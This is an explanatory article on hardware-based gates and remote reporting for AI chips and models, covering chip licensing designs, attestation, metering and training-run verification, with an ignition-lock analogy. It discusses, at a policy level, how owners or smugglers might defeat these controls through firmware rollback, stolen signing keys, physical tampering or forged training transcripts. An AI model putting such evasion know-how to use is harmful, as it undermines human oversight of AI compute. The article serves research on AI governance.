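# Technical gates with remote reporting for controlling access to AI chips and models

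## What a gate with remote reporting is

A breath-alcohol ignition lock keeps a car from starting until the driver blows into it and the breath contains less alcohol than a set level. US courts and licensing agencies order many people convicted of drunk driving to install one. The lock logs every attempt to start the car, and the log goes to a court or a state agency. The lock is a gate, meaning a device or system that blocks an action until a set condition is met. It also does remote reporting, which means automatically sending records of use, attempts, identity or location to a party elsewhere.

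In recent years engineers and policy researchers have proposed the same pairing for artificial intelligence (AI). Training and running the most capable AI models takes a lot of compute, or processing power. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are data-centre processors built for this work, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Governments worry that some users will turn AI to cyberattacks, mass surveillance or the design of biological weapons. A gate could refuse such a user, and remote reporting could alert somebody to the attempt. Whether the pairing would work on chips, rented computing power and models is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one, and the car version illustrates both.

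### The parts of the system

Any such system has a condition, a sensor, a block, a record, a recipient and a response. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, publishes voluntary standards for ignition locks that cover the first four. Under its *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), testers set the condition at 0.02 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. *Keeping Alcohol Out of the Driver's Seat* (2015), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives the legal limit for driving as 0.08, four times as high.

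The sensor is a breath analyser, and NHTSA allows it some error. At a reading of 0.008 the lock may wrongly block the car no more than once in 20 trials, and at 0.032 it may wrongly let the car start no more than once in 20. The authorities want to know whether the driver is sober, but the sensor only detects alcohol in whatever air reaches it, so NHTSA's testers try to fool it with a plastic bag of air, a foam cup of warm water and a tube of absorbent. This problem is worse for an AI chip, which can count its own calculations, because that count is only loosely related to how dangerous the resulting model is.

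After a failed test, the block keeps the ignition off for a while before the driver can try again. The record lists each attempt in order, with its date, time, outcome and alcohol reading, along with any sign of tampering. A rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature requires the lock to transmit each violation as soon as it has a wireless connection, together with the ten breath-sample sequences before it. The recipients include the state transport department, police, courts, probation officers and treatment providers, who can all look up the data. In Arizona, the response to tampering and certain other violations is six to twelve more months on the lock, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Do you monitor the interlock?*.

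The recipient of the reports and the response to them cause a good deal of the trouble. An ignition lock in use for a year stores about 2,500 breath tests. Taylor, Voas and colleagues (2017) studied nine US states in *Interlock Data Utilization* and found 10 to 12 companies selling locks, each with its own report format, and no common definition of a violation. Checking violations and handling appeals took substantial staff time. Some states let the companies filter the data first, which saved money but raised questions about conflicts of interest. An agency collecting records from AI chips would have to solve the same problems, and improving the chips would not solve them.

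### What each half does alone

Gates and reports also exist separately, which gives four cases.

| Case | On the road | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | An ordinary car | A chip that its owner runs with no licence check and no outside monitoring |
| Gate only | A voluntary ignition lock with private results | A chip that slows down once it has used up a prepaid allowance of computation |
| Report only | An electronic logger that records a truck driver's hours | A cloud company that notifies the government when a foreign customer trains a large model |
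| Both | A court-ordered ignition lock | A chip that must keep showing a distant server where it is, and stops working if it fails to |

Intoxalock's *Voluntary Car Breathalyzer Program* offers drivers a gate-only lock. It blocks the engine in the usual way, but in most states nobody reports the results to the authorities. The AI example in the gate-only row is offline licensing, a proposal described in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report-only example comes from a 2023 US executive order that was meant to require such notices from cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

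A gate on its own can fail without anyone finding out. NHTSA tests breath-alcohol ignition locks for two kinds of cheating. When testers give the lock a fake breath sample, the car must not start. When they hot-wire the car to bypass the lock, the engine runs, but the lock still passes if its log shows that the ignition was on without a breath test. The lock can't prevent this kind of cheating, so the log is needed to detect it. Without a report, the authorities learn of a bypass only when something else goes wrong, if they learn of it at all.

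Failed attempts are also informative. Taylor and colleagues list three measures that predict whether a driver will offend again, including the share of tests between 7 and 9 in the morning that detect alcohol. The gate works each time it stops a trip after one of these tests, but without a record, no one can use the failed tests to predict reoffending.

A report on its own, by contrast, doesn't stop the violation. The logger records that the driver is over his hours, but the truck keeps moving. The report helps only if someone reads it in time and has power over the person it concerns. Arizona has that power over its own drivers, but a US agency has much less over a company in a country that declines to cooperate. A training run that lasts weeks leaves time to act on a report, whereas a report that someone has copied a model arrives after the loss.

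Combining a gate with remote reporting lets each protect the other. The gate can enforce the reporting, as in NHTSA's test of servicing. The lock runs for 30 days and then prompts the driver to bring the car in so that a technician can maintain the lock and download its log. If the driver does not do this within seven more days, the car will not start. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests the same arrangement for AI, in which a chip loses its permission to run if its user refuses a legally required check.

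The drawback of this arrangement is that a breakdown in reporting can also stop someone who has done nothing wrong. A missed appointment will stop a driver from starting the car, and a lost network connection might stop a data centre from using its chips. NHTSA left it to the states to decide whether an ignition lock should have an emergency override.

### Four points where access can be gated

Engineers count AI computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform that many, while 10,000 such chips at full speed would take under twelve days, so large-scale training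 is done on big clusters of chips. Metering means counting how much computation a chip or customer has used.

The first point of control is the chip's operation. CNAS's design puts a small security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module checks that the chip has valid, current firmware, the low-level software that controls how a device starts and runs. It can also require a chip licence, which is a digitally signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down. This gate stays with the chip, even across borders. It does not control chips that lack the mechanism, and new chips take years to replace old ones.

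Renting compute is the second point. Most people who use AI chips do not own them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever physically holds a chip can keep others off it, if necessary by unplugging it. A cloud company already records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. This gate needs no new hardware, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 such mechanisms, rates it deployable now. But a refused customer can go to another company or another country, or split the work among several providers, and the gate does not affect anyone who owns the chips they use.

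A third gate controls access to a hosted model, which stays on its developer's servers and answers requests that customers send over the internet. The developer can verify a customer's identity, refuse particular requests, keep a log and close the account. This gate allows the finest control of the four because the developer can examine each request, whereas a chip licence covers only chips and computation. It works only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

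The fourth point of control is the decryption of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission, and Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal even weights that a company has never released. To guard against this, a developer can encrypt the weights, which makes the file useless without a key, and have a server release the key only to an approved machine running approved software. The gate then applies wherever the file is copied, but it fails permanently once anyone extracts a decrypted copy.

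### Signatures, attestation and confidential computing

Three of these gates may have to rely on a message from a machine that the recipient cannot see. Digital signatures are the basic tool for checking such a message. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Combining the private key with a message produces a signature. Anyone can then check the signature using the message and the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed or if a different private key produced the signature. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

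Gates and reports use signatures in opposite directions. The authority signs a chip licence, and the chip needs only the authority's public key to check it, but the designers must keep the chip's owner from replacing that key. Reports are signed by the chip so that someone far away can check them. The chip must therefore hold a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge its reports. In both cases, the signature shows which key signed the contents and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't show that they are true.

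Attestation builds on this. A device signs a statement of its identity and the software it runs, and a verifier can check that statement remotely. Ansari describes most of the steps for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware before running it. It can then compute a short fingerprint of that firmware, called a hash, and sign a report containing it. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. To prevent the owner from replaying an old report, the verifier first sends a random number that the chip must include in its report.

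The same exchange also serves as a ping-based location check, which gives a rough idea of where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so if a signed reply comes back after *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

Confidential computing uses hardware isolation to hide data from the machine's operator while the machine processes it. The isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, shuts out the operating system and, in principle, even the machine's owner. Together with attestation, confidential computing could let a company show that a training run stayed under some limit without revealing its data or its model. The trusted execution environment is also the natural place to decrypt weights that the machine's owner should never see.

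Ansari recounts repeated successful attacks on SGX, Intel's version of this technology for ordinary processors, and notes that makers generally do not claim to defend against sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about other tenants or a prying administrator, but it is a serious gap when the person under restriction has the chip in his own building, as the drunk driver has the lock in his own car.

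### Why start with chips

The US government already gates AI chips at the border through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs these controls and decides which products need an export licence, the government's permission to ship them abroad. (This is different from a chip licence, which is a file the chip checks.) BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

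Once a chip has shipped, this gate has no further effect. In late 2024 CNAS wrote that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip after export. It cited a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then sent them on to China.

The argument for controlling chips starts from the fact that AI needs three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues compare them on how easily outsiders can detect the input, exclude people from it and measure it, and on how few suppliers it has. In their judgement, compute rates high on all four properties, while data and algorithms rate high on none. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. When they wrote, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print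 the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost once somebody publishes it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the fair objection that policy stays centred on compute because chips suit the enforcement methods that export officials already have. Chips are easy to inspect, which is a good reason to think controls on them can work but doesn't show that the danger lies there. These controls may also be becoming less effective. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year, and Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

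Sastry and colleagues also concede that controls on compute are much less effective against small-scale use, especially once the weights are public, because running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it. A large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run.

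## Engineering proposals: chips that need a licence to run

Unlike an export licence, which applies once, when a chip crosses a border, a chip licence would apply for as long as anyone used the chip. Researchers have published several designs for such licences since 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the one that is easiest to understand, which might need only a firmware update on some chips.

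### From the factory to the halt

The manufacturer must give each chip an identity number that its owner can read but can't change, and the public key of whoever will grant the licences. Petrie's design stores that key in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. If an owner replaces the key, the signature becomes invalid and the chip won't start. The regulator keeps the matching private key.

To get a licence, the owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file and sends it back. The file contains that number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal timer). Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

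When the chip starts, or when it has used up its last allowance, the firmware looks in memory for a licence and makes four checks:

1. The identity number must match the chip.
2. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance must be a sensible figure, for instance not a negative one.
4. The signature must match the regulator's public key.

If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing.

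The identity number stops an owner from copying one licence onto thousands of chips, and the serial number stops him from loading the same licence repeatedly. The record of used serial numbers has to be in memory that the owner can't rewrite, or he could restore an older copy of the record and reuse the licence. He might also try to reinstall firmware from before licensing existed, which carries the manufacturer's genuine signature. Chips can block this with a ratchet, a stored minimum version number that can only go up.

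Petrie counts cycles rather than FLOP because he only wants to turn chips on or off, and every AI chip can already count cycles. Counting cycles also avoids the need for a reliable clock, which a licence with an expiry date would require. Without such a clock, a chip with no outside connection would have to rely on whatever date its owner set.

### Working offline, and what a renewal reports

Engineers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip checks the licence with a key it already holds and needs no connection while it works. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet, or "air-gapped". Their operators could collect their chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator or enter them on a website, and carry the licences back in. NVIDIA already does something similar for its virtual-GPU software, letting an air-gapped machine obtain a licence from a file on the machine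 itself.

A chip sends no reports while it uses up a prepaid allowance, so reporting happens only when the owner requests a renewal. The regulator learns from each request at least that somebody wants to keep using a particular chip. Petrie would also let the regulator ask for the owner's details, the purpose and the location. The chip can add a signed attestation of its firmware version and of the licences it has used. A regulator could then refuse a new licence until the chip proves that it has used up the old one, which would help prevent owners from stockpiling licences in case the regulator stops granting them.

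But much of this information comes from the owner, who may lie. The chip can confirm its identity, firmware and use of licences, but not who is using it or for what. The smuggler in the Malaysian case could have kept applying for licences through his shell company and forwarded the licences to China. Petrie accepts that false applications would get through. He relies on random inspections to catch them, after which the regulator would stop licensing the missing chips. A ping-based location check could do some of the inspectors' work remotely.

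### Four designs from 2024

The proposals differ mainly in which part of the chip makes the check and how much physical attack it has to withstand.

A January 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers proposes that a dedicated security module enforce the licences, which either the manufacturer or a regulator could issue. CNAS expects chip designers to develop this in stages. They could first use firmware updates to put an early version on chips bound for places where smuggling is likely. Next, they would make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open them leaves lasting marks for an inspector to find. Full tamper-proofing would come later. The protection a chip needs depends on its user, so CNAS distinguishes settings where users barely try to cheat from those where they cheat in secret or attack the chip openly.

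Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published a related design in the same month. According to Ansari, they noticed that the H100 already counts its floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses, and they proposed adding limits that a licence would set. When the licence expired, the chip would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. They compared this to Intel On Demand, a product that locks some processor features until the customer pays. Ansari considers reusing the existing counters the cheapest approach and the weakest against a determined attacker, because chip engineers built the counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

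Petrie's firmware design followed in April 2024. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He bases his claim that the H100 could support the design on a passage in Nvidia's product brief, which lists firmware checks and protection against reinstalling old versions. The design offers little defence against physical attacks on the chip, and Petrie presents it as a stopgap until better hardware arrives.

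The fourth design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), is far more ambitious. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo, set the goal of making it impossible to bypass the check without permanently ruining the chip, even with highly sophisticated tampering. It suggested batteries to keep the tamper sensors working during shipping, and nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, to destroy a chip under attack.

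Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, worked the idea out more fully. In their design, the AI chip and its memory sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which handles everything going to and from the AI chip. It could therefore apply finer rules than on or off, such as requiring a licence only for computations above a certain size, or keeping a model's weights from leaving unless they are encrypted. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes the private key it uses to sign statements, and it can also blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the chip. Even without a licence rule, the guarantee processor would block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update every three months or so.

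| Design | What makes the check | What happens at expiry | Defence against physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | A security module | The chip stops | Tamper evidence first, then tamper-proofing |
| RAND | The chip's own counters, with added limits | Performance falls to 1 percent | Little in existing chips |
| Petrie's firmware | Firmware | The chip halts | Little beyond what the chip already has |
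| flexHEG | A guarantee processor | The chip stops, or falls back to simple, restrictive rules | An enclosure that wipes keys and can disable the chip |

The original idea behind flexHEG was a gate with no remote reporting. Each chip would check its own compliance, which, according to the memo, would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and inspections. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions would probably need some reporting. A chip can't detect malicious intent, since a search for security holes looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. It would also be hard to justify complete trust in an enclosure with little real-world use, so inspectors would have to visit the chips and would need a list of their locations.

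### Later versions

All four designs rely mostly on one component, which an attacker has to defeat only once per chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove that weakness by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a minor but essential job, such as routing a packet of data left or right. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on. To get more, it generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and waits for a licence that the authority has signed for that exact number, so an old licence won't work.

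The blocks would take up little room. Petrie puts each at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The security argument is that an attacker's chances of disabling each block multiply. Suppose he has a 99 percent chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip. If he gets one try at each and the attempts are independent, his chance of disabling a thousand blocks is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. This reasoning applies well to attacks in which a mistake ruins the chip, such as editing its circuits with a focused ion beam. It applies much less well to attacks that he can repeat, and not at all to a stolen signing key or a design error that all the blocks share. To guard against shared errors, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

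Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power use. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that this protection takes up chip area and design effort. Ansari agrees that physical attacks scale badly. A government laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but altering thousands would make little economic sense. He worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

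The blogger struct (2024) compares the CNAS and RAND designs to digital rights management, the technology that media companies use to stop customers copying films and games. The comparison is fair, because in both cases the lock has to restrain the person holding the device. It also suggests that a lock can be useful without being perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, says only that licensing in firmware would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not that it would be perfectly secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use the same mechanism for a much more demanding purpose. A central authority would renew each chip's FLOP budget and could halt large-scale AI development by refusing renewals. A few hundred cracked chips would hardly matter to an export official, but they might matter a great deal to a government that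 had agreed to a worldwide pause and suspected another of cheating.

### A 30-day licence in numbers

Take a chip that can do 10^15 FLOP a second and spends 40 percent of that capacity on useful work. There are 2.592 million seconds in 30 days, so one licence covers

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would need about 96,000 such chips to finish within one licence term. Spread over three terms, it would need about 32,000 chips but still about 96,000 licences. A regulator could therefore limit an owner's total compute by limiting how many licences it signs. The regulator couldn't tell from the licences whether the chips had trained one large model or many small ones. If the licences count cycles, as Petrie's do, it would also have to guess at the 40 percent.

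The licence also limits what a smuggler gains. Once the regulator learns that a chip has gone missing and refuses to renew its licence, the chip can run for at most 30 more days. If diversions happen at random points in the term, the average is 15 days, though this is somewhat low because a careful smuggler would move the chips just after a renewal. At the performance assumed here, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case could have done about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a full 30-day term, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

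Petrie's firmware is stricter than this in one respect, because the unspent part of a licence disappears when the chip loses power. Someone who unplugs a chip and ships it abroad can then run it only with any unused licences they have saved. Honest owners also lose part of a licence at every restart.

Shorter licence terms reduce how long a smuggled chip can be used, but they also require the owner to renew more often, with a risk of being cut off each time. The last column below assumes that chips renew on staggered dates and only when their licences run out.

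| Term | Renewals a year for 100,000 chips | Longest use after diversion | Average use after diversion | Chips that stop in a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36.5 million | 1 day | 12 hours | All |
| 7 days | 5.2 million | 7 days | 3.5 days | 43% |
| 30 days | 1.2 million | 30 days | 15 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 0.4 million | 90 days | 45 days | 3% |

Computers would sign the licences, so the number of renewals is probably manageable. Petrie's 2025 design needs vastly more of them, since each block has its own. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, at two licences per block per day, would use 3.65 trillion in five years. (He gives 36 trillion, which looks like a slip.)

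The outages are more serious. Training runs one job across thousands of chips, and losing a tenth of them at once could stop the rest. Letting owners renew a week early would keep any outage shorter than a week from stopping their chips, although a diverted chip could then run for up to 37 days. Petrie suggests licences lasting several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

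Hardware may also limit how short a licence's term can be. Petrie would burn one-way fuses on the chip to keep a secure record of used licences, and he guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses and a five-year life could take a new licence only every 18 days. A chip could avoid this limit by sending a fresh request each time it starts, but it would then need the regulator after every restart.

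### Who holds the keys

Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licences, which would make the gate worthless. Petrie would keep the key away from chip manufacturers because they have commercial reasons not to turn customers down, though they could still deliver licences that a regulator has signed. But a manufacturer's own firmware-signing key is just as dangerous, because anyone who has it could produce genuine-looking firmware without the licence check. Bribing an employee might be enough to get it.

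Petrie's 2025 paper suggests that the authority store its keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without releasing the key. It also suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft unlocks only one batch, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. How easily the authority could recover from a theft depends on where the chips store the public key. A firmware update could replace a key stored in firmware, though an owner with forged licences has little reason to install it. The 2025 design builds the public key permanently into the circuits, which stops owners from tampering with it but also stops the authority from replacing it.

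Losing the keys would be as bad as having them stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Keeping encrypted backups in different places would reduce this risk, but each backup gives attackers another place to try to steal the keys.

Joint signing involves a similar trade-off, since requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but chips easier to shut down. Suppose six regulators hold keys and a licence needs any four of their signatures. A thief would have to steal four keys to forge a licence, but three regulators could shut down every chip by refusing to sign or losing their keys.

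Ansari thinks better engineering can't remove the political objection to these controls. Chip-producing states, above all the United States, could switch off other countries' computing, and buyers would resent it. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent, has no power to disable a reactor remotely. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, questions whether foreign customers would still trust US technology that contained such controls.

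Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could need approval from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. Ansari sees this as a way to weaken any single party's control over the off-switch. A majority rule would do that, but a unanimity rule would strengthen each government's control, because the chip stops by default and any one government could stop it by declining to sign. The default also means that a backlog at the licensing office, or a budget dispute that closed it, would have the same effect as a deliberate refusal.

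A gentler kind of expiry would limit the harm. Under RAND's 1 percent rule, the 30-day training run would take more than eight years. The owner could still save his work, but a company serving customers from those chips would effectively be out of business. The flexHEG fallback looks better because an expired chip could revert to a simple rule, such as a limit on how many chips may work together, and the authorities could promise in advance that certain uses would always stay available. Petrie and colleagues also keep the self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The courts would have to decide whether a shutdown counts as a seizure of the owner's property.

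### Chips already sold

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. According to Ansari, the same report allowed another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The main attraction of Petrie's firmware version is its speed, because in principle it could be installed on chips that customers already own.

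In practice, it could reach the customers who cooperate. A government could order owners in its own territory to install the update. Elsewhere, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future chip purchases, with an attestation proving that the owner has installed the update and moved the ratchet forward. Cloud companies that buy new chips every year would probably comply. A smuggler has no warranty to lose, and his chips will still run the old firmware until somebody moves the ratchet.

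Most proposals for new chips offer the manufacturer access to markets as an incentive. A follow-up from CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. Nvidia would then have a reason to build the features, but foreign buyers would have a reason to accept them only while chips without a lock are scarce or slower.

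### How close these designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. The table lists those that matter most for gates and remote reporting.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, refusal of cloud customers, export controls, inspections, legal duties to report large training runs |
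| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, location checks in software, chip registries, attestation on existing commercial hardware |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches, remote disablement, hardware-enforced licences, flexHEG |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to construction | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, networking limits built into chips |

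Every mechanism that would stop a chip from running without a licence is in the lower half of the table. Joint approval by several governments, the main reply to the worry about who holds the keys, is in the bottom row. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. He rates remote disablement as technically at the research and development stage and politically speculative.

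The ratings come from a review of work published between 2022 and 2026, so they would miss anything a chip company has built and not disclosed. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. He is also a little harsh on a basic firmware licence, since he rates attestation on existing commercial hardware as near-term, and Petrie's design uses much the same components. Still, Petrie thought in April 2024 that chips could have such a licence within a year, and the flexHEG memo set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Just over three months later, Ansari still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms without one. A press article reproduced by CNAS (2024) mentions a smaller demonstration from November 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an ordinary processor rather than a cluster of licensed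 AI chips.

Design papers can show that a protocol is logically sound and that its circuits would fit on the chip, but not how hard it would be to break, because that depends on details that manufacturers keep private and on attackers' ingenuity. Petrie couldn't find out how much secure memory the H100 has left for recording licences. He proposes paying outside researchers to find flaws, and CNAS suggests a public prize for breaking the security features of today's chips. The prize could begin before anyone builds a licensing system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic.

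The rate of false lockouts is also unknown. NHTSA can measure how often an ignition lock wrongly blocks a sober driver because it has real locks to test. In the cluster of 96,000 chips, a fault that wrongly rejected one valid licence in 10,000 would stop nine or ten chips every month. If it rejected one in ten million, it would stop one chip about every nine years.

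## Engineering proposals: reporting what is being computed

A regulator who signs chip licences can work out roughly how much computing an owner could do, but not what the owner did with it. For that, the regulator needs a report, either from the chip or from the cloud company that rents it out. A chip can sign records of its activity wherever it is, including in its owner's building. A cloud company can start reporting on its customers without new hardware, but the regulator has to trust the company. Some of the largest AI developers also run their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

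### How a machine proves what it is running

Intel (2026) documents a working attestation service for two of Nvidia's AI chips, the H100 and the newer B200. A company could use it to check a rented machine before sending it a secret model. The exchange has five steps:

1. Intel's service issues a nonce, so that the machine's operator can't send in an old report.
2. Software on the machine collects a report from each GPU. It contains the nonce and the hashes of the chip's firmware and driver (the software that operates the GPU), and the chip signs it. Attached certificates link the chip's key to Nvidia.
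3. The machine sends these reports to Intel, along with similar evidence about its main processor. Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the rest to Nvidia.
4. Nvidia checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates. It then compares the hashes with its "golden measurements", the reference values for genuine versions.
5. Nvidia returns a signed result. Intel verifies it and issues a signed token, in which a single true-or-false entry summarises the result for up to eight GPUs.

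The GPU part of Intel's sample token lists the chip's model, its unique number, its firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging is off, but not how much the chip has computed. The token also relies heavily on Nvidia, which makes the chip, holds the reference values and judges the result. This works better for a customer who trusts Nvidia than for a foreign government that doesn't. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel normally issues no token, so a gate that needed a fresh token would shut out honest owners too. Intel also offers a local checker, but that checker still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

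Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated attestation on current hardware.

### Metering

A chip needs a meter to report how much computation it has done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one that counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, ideally inside a trusted execution environment. The chip generates its own key pair, and the regulator receives the public key before measurement starts. The chip then signs each reading. Subtracting last month's reading from this month's gives the month's use, and the chip could send that figure whenever its owner applied for a new chip licence.

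The total sets an upper limit on the size of any model the owner trained in that time. Like a count of licences, though, it doesn't show how the owner divided the work. An owner could also report only half the chips in a training run.

For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues also want to verify which chips work together. Each chip could have a cryptographic identity and check its neighbours' identities before exchanging data with them. However, a server or network switch detects only the devices connected directly to it, so somebody would have to combine many partial maps into a trustworthy map of the whole cluster. The map would also keep changing, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and technicians replace them.

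### Checking a training run against its record

A meter reading can't show what data a company used or what the finished model can do. The idea of verifying such details through the chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. The proposal starts from the fact that a model's weights sit in the chips' memory during training, with a different part of the model on each chip.

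In his design, the firmware briefly pauses the chip at random moments, copies the weights to the owner's storage and computes a hash of them. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The hash either stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. In the server version, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges the hash, so this version is a gate with remote reporting.

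Meanwhile, the company keeps a training transcript, which records its settings, its training data in order and full copies of the weights at intervals. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the company has to produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspectors repeat only a few segments. They load one saved copy of the weights, train on the recorded data for *k* steps and compare their result with the next saved copy. The segment passes if

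‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where W is the company's copy, W′ is the inspectors' result and ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because tiny hardware differences make even two honest runs drift apart. To keep the data and weights secret, the inspectors would do all this on a small offline cluster that both sides trust. If the transcript passes, they can use it to count the FLOP, search the data for banned material or test the model.

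Inspectors would need to check only a few chips to catch a large training run. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and wants to do 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP of forbidden training in 30 days, which takes about 49,000 chips at full speed. If each chip saves weights once every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one hash from that month. A chip picked at random from all 100,000 then has a 47 percent chance of revealing the run, and checking four chips will catch it 92 percent of the time. Four inspections a month is about 48 a year. (Shavit's table gives 60, apparently from a rougher approximation.) Strictly, the calculation applies to a run that reaches twice the legal limit, since weights from the first half don't break the rule.

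For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the same owner would face about 24,300 inspections a year, so the method suits only very large runs. Shavit estimates that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The transcript check is the weak point. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions, which were meant to settle who owned a model. Shavit needs a stronger version because a cheating company has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. One defence is to require the company to file a hash of its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will log. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where some of the training data doesn't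 exist until the model produces it.

Shavit also found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the remaining chips.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two problems. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of compute were as described, and that there were no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. The second check is needed because a company can keep a perfect transcript of one training run and hide another.

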